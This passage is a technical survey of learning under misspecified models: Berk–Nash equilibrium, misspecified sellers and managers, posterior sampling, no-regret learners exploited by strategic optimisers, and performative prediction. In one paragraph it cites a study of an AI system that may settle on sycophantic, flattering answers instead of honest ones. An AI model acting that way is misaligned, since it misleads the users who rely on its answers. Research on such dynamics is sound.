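Consider first a learner that only watches. Its observations come independently from a true distribution Q, and it considers a set of candidates Q_θ, none of which is Q. The KL divergence, which RLHF uses to keep a policy near its starting point, here measures how badly a candidate fits:

KL(Q‖Q_θ) = E[log(q(Y)/q_θ(Y))].

Here q(Y) is the true probability of the observation Y, q_θ(Y) is its probability under the candidate, and E averages over the true distribution. The divergence is zero for a perfect fit and positive otherwise. Berk proved in 1966 that a Bayesian learner's beliefs concentrate on the candidates with the smallest divergence. If only one candidate has the smallest divergence, the learner becomes certain of it.

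Each observation multiplies the odds between two candidates by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. It therefore changes the logarithm of the odds, on average, by the difference between the candidates' divergences. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) gives the example of a fair coin and a learner who thinks the probability of heads must be 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. The learner ends up certain that it is 0.6, which has a divergence of about 0.020, compared with 0.087 for the next best candidate, 0.3. After 100 flips, the odds of 0.6 over 0.3 have typically grown by a factor of about 800.

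When two candidates tie for the best fit, the learner may never settle on either. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only 0.25 and 0.75 as the probability of heads. Both fit equally badly, so the log-odds between them follow a random walk. The learner becomes almost certain of one, later almost certain of the other, and keeps switching.

When outcomes have normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the divergence is the squared error of the predicted average divided by 2σ². The best-fitting candidate is then the one with the smallest squared error, which the greedy algorithm's least-squares fit also selects.

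### When actions choose the data

A learner that acts sees more data from the actions it takes more often. If it takes action a for a share s(a) of the time, a candidate's overall misfit is

K(s, θ) = Σₐ s(a) · KL(Q(·|a)‖Q_θ(·|a)).

Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, built a general theory on this weighted sum. A pattern of actions s is a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* if some belief puts weight only on candidates that minimise K(s, θ) and makes every action in the pattern a best choice. They proved that if the learner's behaviour settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium. Behaviour may never settle, and exact optimisers may not reach every equilibrium.

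The older idea of *self-confirming equilibrium* requires beliefs to agree with everything the learner observes, so they can be wrong only about things that never happen under its current behaviour. A greedy learner stuck on a decoy has this kind of wrong belief, and trying the neglected action would correct it. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) points out that a Berk–Nash belief only has to minimise the misfit between its predictions and what the learner observes, even if the minimum is above zero. The learner may therefore mispredict the results of actions it takes regularly.

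One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is an instructor who hears a student perform, praises or criticises the performance, and hears the student again. The two performances are independent, so the feedback has no effect. But the instructor assumes that the second performance equals the first plus some effect of the feedback. Suppose the instructor criticises every below-average performance and praises the rest. On average, criticised students then improve by 0.8 standard deviations and praised students get worse by 0.8, because a more ordinary performance tends to follow an unusually bad or good one. The instructor concludes that criticism works and starts criticising some good performances too.

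Choosing between praise and criticism at random would help this instructor. The average change would then be zero after both, so the instructor would see no advantage in either. Trying each one more often in the same way would not help, because the instructor already sees the results of both all the time.

A wrong model can also be harmless. In another example, a worker faces a progressive tax but believes the marginal rate is constant. A worker who fits a straight line with an intercept to past tax bills estimates the correct marginal rate at their current income and chooses the right amount of work, at least when income shocks are normally distributed. A worker who forces the line through zero mistakes the average rate for the marginal rate and works too much.

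### A seller who never settles on a price

Nyarko showed in 1991 that a myopic seller with a wrong model of demand can keep switching prices forever. In Esponda and Pouzo's version, the seller charges either 2 or 10. Sales average 34 at the low price and 2 at the high price, so revenue averages 68 and 20, respectively. The seller believes that average sales equal α − β × price, with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. The true values, α = 42 and β = 4, are outside the ranges the seller considers possible.

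If the seller keeps charging 2, the best-fitting permitted line has α = 40 and β = 3. It predicts sales of 10 at the high price, for revenue of 100, so the seller raises the price. Sales then fall to 2. Every permitted line that fits this result predicts revenue of more than 50 at the low price, so the seller lowers the price again.

The price never settles, but Esponda and Pouzo's survey shows that the share of time spent at each price converges. The seller ends up charging 10 in one period out of 36. The fitted line then has α = 40 and β = 10/3 and predicts revenue of about 66.7 at both prices. Both forecasts stay wrong forever, because true revenue is 68 at the lower price and 20 at the higher one. Yet actual revenue also averages 66.7, so a seller who compared only total revenue with the forecast would find no error. The cycling reduces revenue by 48/36 ≈ 1.3 per period, about 2% of the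 best possible revenue.

### A seller who loses by experimenting

*Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) studies such a seller when a third price is available and the seller cares about the future. The prices are −1, 0 and 1, on a scale where 0 is a middle price. Profits are also on a shifted scale, so a negative profit need not be an actual loss. The true average profit at price a is −a² − 0.3. The seller considers two hypotheses. Under H₁ the average profit is −a(a − 2), and under H₀ it is −a(a + 2).

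| Price | Profit under H₁ | Profit under H₀ | True profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |

The seller observes profits with noise of size σ and updates p, the probability of H₁, by Bayes' rule. Under the seller's model, the expected profit is 4p − 3 at price 1, 1 − 4p at price −1, and 0 at price 0. A myopic seller therefore charges 1 if p is above 3/4, −1 if p is below 1/4, and 0 in between.

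Suppose p starts at 0.9. The myopic seller charges 1 and earns −1.3 on average. That is 2.3 below H₁'s prediction but only 1.7 above H₀'s, so the evidence favours H₀ and p falls. When p reaches 3/4, the seller switches to price 0. Both hypotheses predict the same profit there, so nothing the seller observes can change p, and the price stays at 0. The seller expects to earn 0 but earns −0.3 on average, so its beliefs are wrong even about the price it charges. Price 0 is still the most profitable price, because −a² is never positive and so no price earns more than −0.3 on average.

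A patient seller does worse. Fudenberg and colleagues describe patience by a discount rate r, so that a profit t units of time from now counts e^(−rt) times as much as a profit now. If r is below 6/σ², the seller never charges 0. At p = ½, charging 1 brings an expected profit of −1 at once, a full unit less than charging 0. But the seller is sure that one of the hypotheses is true, and that knowing which would bring a profit of 1 from then on. Setting p = ½ in Fudenberg and colleagues' solution shows that the seller expects experimenting to yield a discounted average profit of

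2/√(1 + rσ²/2) − 1

per unit of time. This is zero when r = 6/σ² and positive for any lower rate. With σ = 1 and r = 1, it is about 0.63, while price 0 promises nothing.

The experiments never lead to that profit. At price 1, the results favour H₀ and move the seller towards −1. At price −1, they favour H₁ by the same margin and move the seller back. The seller's belief wanders over the whole range between 0 and 1 for ever, and the seller always charges one of the two bad prices. Either one earns −1 − 0.3 = −1.3. The value of exploration is therefore

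−1.3 − (−0.3) = −1

per unit of time, although the seller estimates it at +0.63.

The seller has calculated correctly from false premises. The 0.63 is an average over two possible worlds in which experimenting would eventually lead to a profit of 1, but the real world is neither of them. The theorem that free information cannot hurt therefore doesn't protect the seller.

The myopic seller's success depends just as much on what is true. If H₁ were true and p started at ½, the myopic seller would stay at price 0 and earn 0 for ever, while a seller with r below 6/σ² would experiment, eventually settle on price 1 and earn 1 per unit of time. Under the original truth, patience would make no difference if price 0 were unavailable, because every seller would cycle between −1 and 1.

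Fudenberg and colleagues also examine a choice between a safe arm and a risky one, where neither patience nor myopia guarantees the right choice. The learner believes that the risky arm pays either a high average h or a low average l, but the true average is in between. If the true average is closer to l, a learner that starts on the risky arm eventually abandons it for good, however patient it is. If the true average is closer to h, the learner may keep choosing the risky arm forever. This does not depend on which arm actually pays more. For example, if h = 1, l = 0 and the risky arm really pays 0.4 on average, the learner ends up on a safe arm that pays 0.3, because 0.4 is closer to 0 than to 1.

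### Corrections that make matters worse

The myopic learner in Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, is certain of a flattering falsehood about itself. In one version of their model, output is

a + φ − L(e − φ) + noise,

where a is the learner's ability, φ is an unknown feature of the situation, such as the quality of a manager's team, and e is the learner's action. L is the loss when the action does not suit the situation, so the best action is e = φ. The learner's ability is really A, but it is sure that the figure is higher.

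Suppose a manager overrates their own ability by 1, and each unit of mismatch between e and φ lowers output by about 0.8. The manager starts with the right view of the team and the right action, but output is 1 lower than they expected. Because they never doubt their own ability, they conclude that the team is worse than they thought. Lowering their estimate of the team by about 0.56 explains the whole shortfall. They attribute 0.56 of it to a weaker team and the other 0.44 to an action that now seems unsuitable for that team.

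The manager then adapts the action to this estimate, for instance by supervising more closely. The action no longer suits the team, so output falls and the team looks even worse. If the manager keeps each new action long enough for luck to average out and judges the team by the latest results, the error grows from 0.56 to 1.05, then to 1.49, and eventually to 5. By then, output is 4 below what the team could achieve. A manager who could not change the original action would have kept an error of 0.56 and lost no output.

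If each unit of mismatch lowers output by k, the final error is 1/(1 − k) for each unit of overconfidence. That is 2 when k = 0.5 and 10 when k = 0.9, so the manager ends up further from the right action when a mismatch lowers output more. Underconfidence does much less harm. An underconfident manager first overrates the team, but acting on that belief lowers output, which pulls the estimate back down. The final error is 1/(1 + k) for each unit of underconfidence, which is less than 1.

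Heidhues and colleagues also identify a case in which overconfidence does no lasting harm. If output depends only on the action and the combined ability of manager and team, the manager underrates the team by exactly enough to cancel the overconfidence, and so gets the total right and acts correctly. Overconfidence can even help when there are several learners. Esponda and Pouzo describe a model by Ba and Gindin in which each player's effort makes the other's more valuable, and a little overconfidence leads both to work harder and leaves them better off.

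Planning ahead does not necessarily prevent the spiral. Heidhues and colleagues prove that when output is linear in φ, a learner that plans its actions optimally over time reaches the same false belief as a myopic one. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports a similar pattern in people. Overconfident participants formed increasingly mistaken beliefs, and letting them experiment did not help and sometimes made things worse.

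### Small errors that decide the outcome

In some problems, any error in a learner's model, however small, is enough to mislead the learner. Esponda and Pouzo describe an example by Frick, Iijima and Ishii in which a person tries to learn their own ability θ. The chance of success is effort × θ plus a base rate, and the person slightly underestimates the base rate. The person dislikes effort and benefits from it only while uncertain, so their effort shrinks towards zero as they grow confident.

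Suppose θ is 0.2, the alternative is 0.6, and the base rate is 0.31 but the person thinks it is 0.30. At an effort of 0.5, the success rate is 0.41. The true hypothesis predicts 0.40 and the false one 0.60, so the evidence favours the true one. At an effort of 0.02, the success rate is 0.314. The true hypothesis now predicts 0.304 and the false one 0.312, so the evidence favours the false one.

A person who is nearly sure of the truth therefore makes little effort, receives evidence against it and loses confidence, while a person who is nearly sure of the falsehood receives evidence for it and can remain sure. Frick and colleagues prove that beliefs converge to the highest ability on the list whatever the truth is, even if the error in the base rate is vanishingly small. In the worked case, keeping effort above about 0.05 would make the evidence favour the truth, so extra exploration would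 correct the belief.

### Crediting the wrong action

In Li and Pei (2020), *Misspecified Beliefs about Time Lags*, the learner doesn't rule out the true distribution of outcomes, but it is wrong about how long an action takes to have an effect. Football fans often make this kind of mistake when they credit the current manager with results that owe much to the previous one.

If the learner keeps taking the same action, the mistake is harmless, because yesterday's action is also today's and the learner credits the right one by accident. Li and Pei prove that if the learner's behaviour settles, it settles on the best action. Their proof requires every action to be informative, so it doesn't cover problems with a safe action that gives the learner no information.

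Problems arise when the learner keeps switching between actions. In Li and Pei's main example, each action takes effect one period later, but a myopic learner thinks the effect is immediate. The learner chooses between actions 0 and 1. Outcomes A and B give no reward, and a rare third outcome gives a reward of 1. With one choice of numbers, the third outcome follows action 0 in 2% of cases and action 1 in 1%, so action 0 is better. In the remaining cases, action 0 nearly always produces B, and action 1 nearly always produces A.

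The learner considers the true hypothesis and two false ones. One false hypothesis predicts A about two-thirds of the time whatever the learner does, and leads the learner to take action 0. The other predicts B about two-thirds of the time, and leads it to take action 1. When the learner takes action 0, it sees B, which supports the hypothesis that leads to action 1. When it takes action 1, it sees A and switches back to action 0.

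Each switch also makes the true hypothesis seem less likely to the learner. Just after moving from action 0 to action 1, the learner sees B, a delayed result of action 0, and attributes it to action 1. Under the true hypothesis, action 1 produces B only 1% of the time, so the odds of the true hypothesis against either false one fall by a factor of more than 30. In a period without a switch, they typically rise by a factor of only 1.5 to 3. A learner that starts with little confidence in the true hypothesis will therefore probably never come to believe it, and will take the better action only about half the time. Li and Pei prove that with other distributions, the best action's share can be arbitrarily close to zero, though never exactly zero.

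This learner constantly switches between the two actions, and the switching corrupts its evidence. ε-greedy exploration would add more switches. Keeping each action for many periods at a time would let the learner attribute most outcomes to the right action.

### Posterior sampling

Many practical systems explore by *posterior sampling*, also called Thompson sampling. In each round, the algorithm draws one candidate model at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, and takes the action that is best under that model. It explores less as its uncertainty shrinks. If one of the candidate models is correct, its regret is close to the lowest possible in many settings.

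In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) classify what happens when the learner's model is wrong. They consider two arms and two candidate models that may both be false. If both models recommend the same arm, posterior sampling plays that arm forever, even if the other arm is better, because it never tries an action that none of its candidates recommends. If the models disagree, the outcome depends on which of them better fits the results of each arm.

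| Regime | Results from each model's recommended arm | Long-run beliefs | Average regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | Favour the model that recommends it | Settle on one model, partly by luck | Zero or the full gap between the arms |
| Uniform dominance | Favour the same model on both arms | Settle on that model | Zero if it recommends the better arm, otherwise the full gap |
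| Self-defeating | Favour the other model | Never settle | A fixed part of the gap |

A model can fit better on both arms and still lead the learner to choose the worse one. Suppose the arms have true rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. A model that predicts 0.9 and 1.0 fits far better than one that predicts 3 and 0, but only the second model ranks the better arm first.

Dai and colleagues apply the classification to a seller who is wrong about how strongly customers respond to price. A seller who overestimates the response eventually settles on one price, but one who underestimates it may oscillate forever. Suppose true demand is 7.5 minus the price. In both of the seller's models, each extra unit of price reduces demand by only half a unit. One model predicts demand of 6 at a price of zero and recommends a price of 6, while the other predicts demand of 4 at a price of zero and recommends a price of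 4. At a price of 6, the models predict demand of 3 and 1. True demand is 1.5, which fits the model that recommends 4 better. At a price of 4, they predict 4 and 2. True demand is 3.5, which fits the model that recommends 6 better.

Revenue is 9 at the high price and 14 at the low one. The two forces are equally strong in this case, so the seller charges each price half the time and earns an average of 2.5 less per round than it would by always charging the low price.

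According to Dai and colleagues, the three regimes depend more on the errors in the models than on the decision rule, and other rules based on the same beliefs produce the same broad pattern. Replacing greedy choices with posterior sampling would therefore not stop the oscillation. Their results for longer lists of models are less complete. Under mild symmetry assumptions, it becomes harder for beliefs to keep moving among all the models forever as the list grows, so they should more often settle on one or a few.

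*Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies Berk–Nash analysis to an AI system that can answer honestly or sycophantically (by flattering the user). Depending on the rewards, a system with a wrong model settles on honesty, settles on sycophancy, can settle on either, or alternates between them. With a correct model, exactly one choice is stable unless the two tie.

### If the learner could revise its model

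Almost all of these proofs keep the list of candidate models fixed. Esponda and Pouzo explicitly assume that the learner never suspects its model is wrong and never rejects it in response to evidence. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) notes that most papers in this field take the wrong model as given, and instead examines which wrong models would survive in competition with others.

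The endless cycles depend heavily on this assumption. With σ = 1, 25 units of time at price 1 are enough for the patient seller in the three-price example to estimate the average profit there with a standard error of about 0.2. The estimate, −1.3, is more than eight standard errors from the value expected under either hypothesis. Nyarko's seller believes the noise has a standard deviation of 1, but at the high price it predicts sales of about 6.7 and sees about 2. A routine comparison of forecasts with results at each price would show that both models are wrong. The same check would work in the self-defeating regime of posterior sampling.

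Fudenberg and colleagues give two answers to this objection. First, any sequence of profits is possible under the seller's hypotheses, so a strict Bayesian need never reject them. Second, the analysis describes what happens before a less strict seller runs a test and changes the model.

Overconfidence is harder to detect. At the end of the spiral, the manager who overrates their ability by 1 and underrates the team by 5 correctly expects output to be 4 below its potential. Heidhues and colleagues prove that the learner's forecast errors then have exactly the distribution it expects, so a test based on those errors would not detect the mistake. This result assumes that the learner never lowers its view of its own ability. But they also show that a learner who starts out uncertain about its ability and sees its own contribution too favourably ends up with the same false belief about the team.

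Li and Pei extend the result on time lags to learners who are unsure of the delay and try to learn it, provided that these learners have ruled out the true delay from the start.

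## Proofs about opponents who adapt to a no-regret learner

In the problems covered so far, a fixed rule turned the learner's actions into rewards. In a game, the rewards also depend on another player, who may react to the learner's past moves or plan for its future ones. Some learning algorithms need no assumption about where the rewards come from, but their usual guarantee doesn't account for the other player's reactions or prevent a player who plans ahead from exploiting the learner.

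### What a no-regret algorithm guarantees

In *adversarial* online learning, an opponent may choose any sequence of rewards. The learner's *ordinary regret* (also called external regret) is the total reward the best single action would have earned on that sequence, minus what the learner earned. The best action is chosen in hindsight because actions may not have stable average rewards, as they do in a stochastic bandit. A *no-regret* algorithm ensures that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does.

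*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains that the greedy algorithm lacks this property. Suppose there are two actions, and in each round the opponent sets a reward of 0 for the action the learner is about to take and 1 for the other. The learner gets no reward, although always taking one of the actions would have averaged at least 0.5 per round. An opponent can do this to any deterministic algorithm, so a no-regret learner has to randomise. The standard method, *exponential weights*, chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with that action's total past reward. With k actions and rewards between 0 and 1, its average regret after n rounds is at most 2√(ln k / n), or about 0.017 for two actions and 10,000 rounds.

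### Tit-for-tat

Suppose a learner plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move.

A learner that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 104 after 100 rounds. Ordinary regret holds the opponent's moves fixed, here at one cooperation followed by 99 defections. Always cooperating against those moves would have earned only 3, so defection was the best fixed action and the regret is zero. But if the learner had always cooperated, the opponent would have cooperated too, and the learner would have earned 300.

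Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a measure that includes the opponent's reactions. Let rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the reward in round t, which may depend on all the learner's moves so far. Then

ordinary regret = max over y of Σₜ [rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, y) − rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)],

policy regret = max over y of Σₜ [rₜ(y, …, y) − rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)].

Ordinary regret replaces only the current move and keeps the real history. *Policy regret* replaces the history as well. The two measures rank the two ways of playing in opposite orders:

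| Learner's play over 100 rounds | Reward | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |

A no-regret algorithm therefore learns to defect against tit-for-tat and ends up with a payoff of about 1 per round. Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm can achieve low ordinary regret by provoking the opponent until every action has an equally bad payoff. Two learners that both minimise ordinary regret end up defecting against each other. On the payoff scale in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026), each then earns 0.2 per round, whereas two tit-for-tat players each earn 0.6.

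### Opponents who forget

No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. In the proof by Arora and colleagues, the opponent finds the action that the learner is most likely to take first. If the learner takes it, every action earns a reward of 0 in all later rounds. Otherwise, every action earns 1 in those rounds. With k actions, the learner takes that action first with probability at least 1/k, so its expected policy regret over T rounds is at least (T − 1)/k. Its ordinary regret is zero, because all actions earn the same reward in any given round after the first.

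A less contrived opponent cooperates until the learner first defects, then defects forever. A cooperating learner that defects once to explore gains 2 in that round and loses 2 in each later round. If n rounds remain after the defection, the value of exploring is 2 − 2n.

Low policy regret becomes possible if the opponent reacts only to the learner's last m moves. Tit-for-tat, for instance, has m = 1. Arora and colleagues hold each action for a batch of τ rounds and give the underlying algorithm only the batch's average reward. Suppose the learner in the prisoner's dilemma uses batches of ten against tit-for-tat. A batch of cooperation then averages 3 after cooperation and 2.7 after defection, while a batch of defection averages 1.4 after cooperation and 1 after defection. Cooperation therefore has the higher average whatever the learner did in the previous batch, even though defection gives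 a higher reward in any single round.

If the underlying algorithm has ordinary regret R(J) after J rounds, the batched version has policy regret of at most

τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The middle term covers the first m rounds of each batch, when the opponent is still reacting to the previous batch. For EXP3, a form of exponential weights for learners that see only the reward of the action they took, R grows like √J. Batches of about T^(1/3) rounds then give policy regret of order T^(2/3), so the average policy regret per round shrinks to zero as T grows. The learner doesn't need to know m, but the bound gets worse as the opponent's memory gets longer.

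This method competes only with constant actions, but the best reply to an opponent may be a reactive strategy such as tit-for-tat. Liu and colleagues define a version of policy regret that allows comparison with such strategies. They prove that keeping this regret low requires limits on how much the comparison strategy changes over time and on how much that strategy and the opponents depend on the distant past.

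### Luring a buyer

A seller who knows how a buyer learns can do more harm than tit-for-tat, which is not designed to exploit the learner. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows this for a seller facing a *mean-based* learner, which almost never takes an action whose total past reward is clearly below another's. Formally, over T rounds, if action i's total trails action j's by more than γT, the learner takes i with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks to zero as T grows. Exponential weights and commonly used forms of EXP3 are mean-based.

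In their introductory example, a buyer values an item at ¼ in half the rounds, at ½ in a quarter of them and at 1 in the other quarter. The buyer learns separately what to bid at each value. The best fixed price earns the seller ¼ per round, or 300 over 1,200 rounds. Instead, the seller hands over the item whenever the buyer bids 1, charging nothing for it in the first 600 rounds and 1 after that.

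Each of the buyer's records is counted here as if its value came up in every round. At a value of ¼, bidding 1 has gained 150 by round 600. It then loses ¾ per round, so the buyer keeps bidding for 200 more rounds before the record falls to zero. At a value of ½, bidding 1 has gained 300 by round 600 and then loses ½ per round, so the buyer keeps bidding until the end. At a value of 1, the buyer never loses by bidding. The seller therefore sells every item in the 200 rounds after round 600 and half of the items in the last 400 rounds, and earns 400.

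The seller extracts nearly everything by staggering many such offers. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds and the item is always worth 0.5 to the buyer.

1. Offer 1 is free for 1,000 rounds and then costs 1. By round 1,000, the buyer's record for it stands at 500.
2. Offer 2 gives nothing for those 1,000 rounds, is free for the next 900, and then costs 1. While it is free, its record rises by 0.5 per round and offer 1's falls by 0.5.
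3. The two records meet at 250 after 500 rounds. The buyer has paid 1 in each of those rounds and now switches to offer 2, which stays free for another 400.
4. When offer 2 starts to cost 1, offer 3 becomes free for 810 rounds, and the process repeats. Each free period is a tenth shorter than the last.

If a free period lasts L rounds and the item is worth v, the buyer keeps paying for t rounds afterwards, where vL − (1 − v)t = vt, so t = vL. The free periods together cover nearly all T rounds, so the payments add up to nearly vT, the full value of the items. With 22 offers, the seller collects about 4,500 of the 5,000 in this example, and using more offers with shorter free periods brings the share closer to 100%. Because the payments scale with v, the seller can use the same schedule without knowing v.

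The buyer still has no ordinary regret, since holding any one of these offers throughout would have lost money. Exploration would not help, because Braverman and colleagues prove the result even for a buyer that sees what every possible bid would have earned. The seller sets the whole schedule in advance, so the buyer's bids do not influence later prices. Unlike the learner facing tit-for-tat, this buyer does badly because it is predictable, and would do badly even if it had no effect on its future data.

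The lure works so well because the buyer considers bids above the item's value. If the buyer never makes such bids, the seller can still beat the best fixed price by starting with a high minimum bid and lowering it over time. In the example with three values, one such scheme earns 350 over 1,200 rounds. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the full-extraction result to auctions with several mean-based buyers.

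### What a planner can gain in other games

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked how much such a planner, whom they call the *optimiser*, can gain in games generally. They compared this gain with the *Stackelberg value*, the most the optimiser could earn per round by announcing a fixed mix of actions and letting the learner choose its best reply. Under mild conditions, an optimiser can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner by playing such a mix until the learner adapts.

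Against a mean-based learner with three actions, it can sometimes get much more. In this version of Deng and colleagues' example, each cell gives the optimiser's payoff and then the learner's:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The optimiser gains only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right, but if it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle.

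Suppose instead that the optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. After the first half, the learner's totals are 50 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. A learner that follows the highest total keeps playing Left for about 50 more rounds, until Left's total falls to zero, and then switches to Right. Middle is the best reply to Bottom, but its total does not recover from −500 to zero until the end of the game. The optimiser earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, or 900 in total.

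The learner ends with a total of 0, and no single action would have earned more, so its ordinary regret is zero. But in the 450 rounds when it played Right, Middle would have earned 450. *Swap regret* includes this kind of loss. For each action, it measures how much more the best replacement would have earned in the rounds when the learner played that action.

Deng and colleagues prove that an optimiser cannot earn noticeably more than the Stackelberg value per round against a learner with low swap regret. Each action the learner plays must be close to a best reply to the optimiser's average mix in the rounds where the learner plays it. Otherwise, replacing that action with a better one would help the learner, and its swap regret would be high. When the learner plays near-best replies, the optimiser by definition earns at most about the Stackelberg value. According to *Learning to Play Against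 Unknown Opponents* (2024), the optimiser can then do no better in the long run than play its Stackelberg mix every round.

Low ordinary regret gives the same protection when the learner has only two actions or when one player's gain is always the other's loss, but not in general. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that if a learner does not have low swap regret, then in some game an optimiser can beat the Stackelberg value by an amount that grows linearly with time.

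A learner that resists manipulation may still do badly. Constant defection against tit-for-tat has zero ordinary regret and zero swap regret, because defection is the better reply to either move. Yet the learner earns 1 per round instead of the 3 it would earn by cooperating. Low swap regret limits what the opponent can gain from planning, but it does not lead the learner to cooperate when that would benefit both.

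### What protection costs

The bound on the optimiser's gain can take a long time to become useful. In an example from Hartline, whenever the learner plays the action the optimiser wants, the learner gives up 0.01 and the optimiser gains 1. The Stackelberg value is 0, but a learner whose average swap regret is still 0.005 may play that action half the time, which gives the optimiser 0.5 per round.

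In auctions, protecting a learning buyer from a seller who adapts to it used to require much slower learning. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method of Braverman and colleagues for first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, has regret of order T^(7/8) over T auctions when the buyer's values are continuous. The paper gives a method with regret of order √(T log K), where K is the number of possible bids, and limits the seller's extra revenue to the same order. For a million auctions and 100 possible bids, ignoring constants, the two regret figures are about 178,000 and 2,100. The new method controls a stricter quantity than ordinary regret, calculated by replacing each round's payoff with a straight-line approximation around the buyer's current strategy. The paper also constructs a buyer whose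 ordinary regret is negative, meaning that it does better than any fixed strategy, but from whom the seller still extracts extra revenue that grows in proportion to the number of auctions.

Games with private information or several stages, such as poker, need a different condition. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) gives a necessary and sufficient one, along with an efficient algorithm that meets it. An opponent can then gain at most an amount of order √T above the Stackelberg value. This result requires the learner to observe the opponent's actual moves. A learner that sees only what its own actions would have earned must meet a stronger condition.

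A learner with a limited budget cannot have low regret against every opponent, because whether it spends now or saves, the opponent can make that choice the wrong one. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, show that a budgeted learner can be impossible to manipulate and still lose a constant amount per round against an opponent who never adapts. Their algorithm cannot be manipulated, and it also has low regret when the opponent's behaviour stays the same for long stretches. They also report that, even without budgets, a learner that reacts quickly to change can still be manipulated. One standard algorithm has low regret over every interval of time, but in a game with three actions per player, an optimiser can earn ½ per round against it, when the Stackelberg value is ⅓.

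Manipulation is harder to prevent when one optimiser faces several learners. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) proves that the optimiser may be able to manipulate the group even if each learner has low swap regret. The learners can protect themselves jointly without sharing random numbers, but their algorithms must compute a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) in every round. The paper also shows that, under a standard assumption about computational complexity, no fast algorithm can provide this protection in all games.

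### How much the exploiter must know

An optimiser can exploit a mean-based learner with little information. The seller in the staggered scheme must know that the buyer is mean-based and how many rounds there will be, but not which algorithm the buyer uses or how much the buyer values the item. In other games, the optimiser must also know the learner's payoffs. It can then use its own past moves to calculate the total payoff each of the learner's actions would have earned so far, and Deng and colleagues show that these totals are enough to predict the learner almost perfectly.

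Some attacks require much more knowledge of the learner. The trap on the first move depends on knowing which action the learner is likely to take first. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. To defeat a deterministic learner in this game, the optimiser has to simulate it exactly. The optimiser then wins every round instead of half, as Fikioris and colleagues note. When one player's gain is the other's loss, a no-regret learner limits the optimiser to a surplus that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) finds that the optimiser must exploit the learner's specific update rule to collect the largest possible surplus.

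These schemes can fail if the optimiser misjudges when play will end. In the game with Top and Bottom, an optimiser that planned for 1,000 rounds has earned nothing if play stops after 500. If play continues beyond 1,000 and the optimiser stays with Bottom, the learner moves to Middle, and the optimiser loses its whole gain of 900 within another 450 rounds. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) cites a result by Guruganesh and colleagues that, in contracts with a learning agent, uncertainty about when the relationship will end reduces the advantage of manipulating the agent over offering it a fixed contract.

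## Proofs about models retrained on outcomes they influence

Many people react to a learner's predictions, as drivers do to a traffic forecast, though few try to exploit the learner. The theory of performative prediction studies learners that face such reactions. Its basic form assumes that the same model always causes the same reaction, and analyzes where a learner ends up if it keeps retraining on the resulting data.

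### Stable points and optima

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a model by its parameters θ. Deploying the model produces data with a distribution D(θ), and a loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model predicts an observation z. The *performative risk* is the average loss on the data that the model itself causes:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ).

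A *performative optimum* is a model with the lowest performative risk, where each model is evaluated on the data that result from its own deployment. A stable point only has to predict its own data at least as well as any other model would predict those same data.

Ordinary regret and policy regret differ in the same way. Against tit-for-tat, constant defection is a stable point, but constant cooperation is the optimum.

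Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is +1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, so the prediction shifts it in the prediction's own direction with strength ε. The stable point is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimum is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2, and X is +1. The stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads, and the true probability is then exactly 75%. The optimum predicts 83%, although the true probability is then only 77%. Overstating the probability makes the forecast less accurate, but it also makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. On balance, the optimum has a lower average squared error (0.1833) than the stable model (0.1875), even though only the stable model's prediction matches the true probability.

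### When retraining converges

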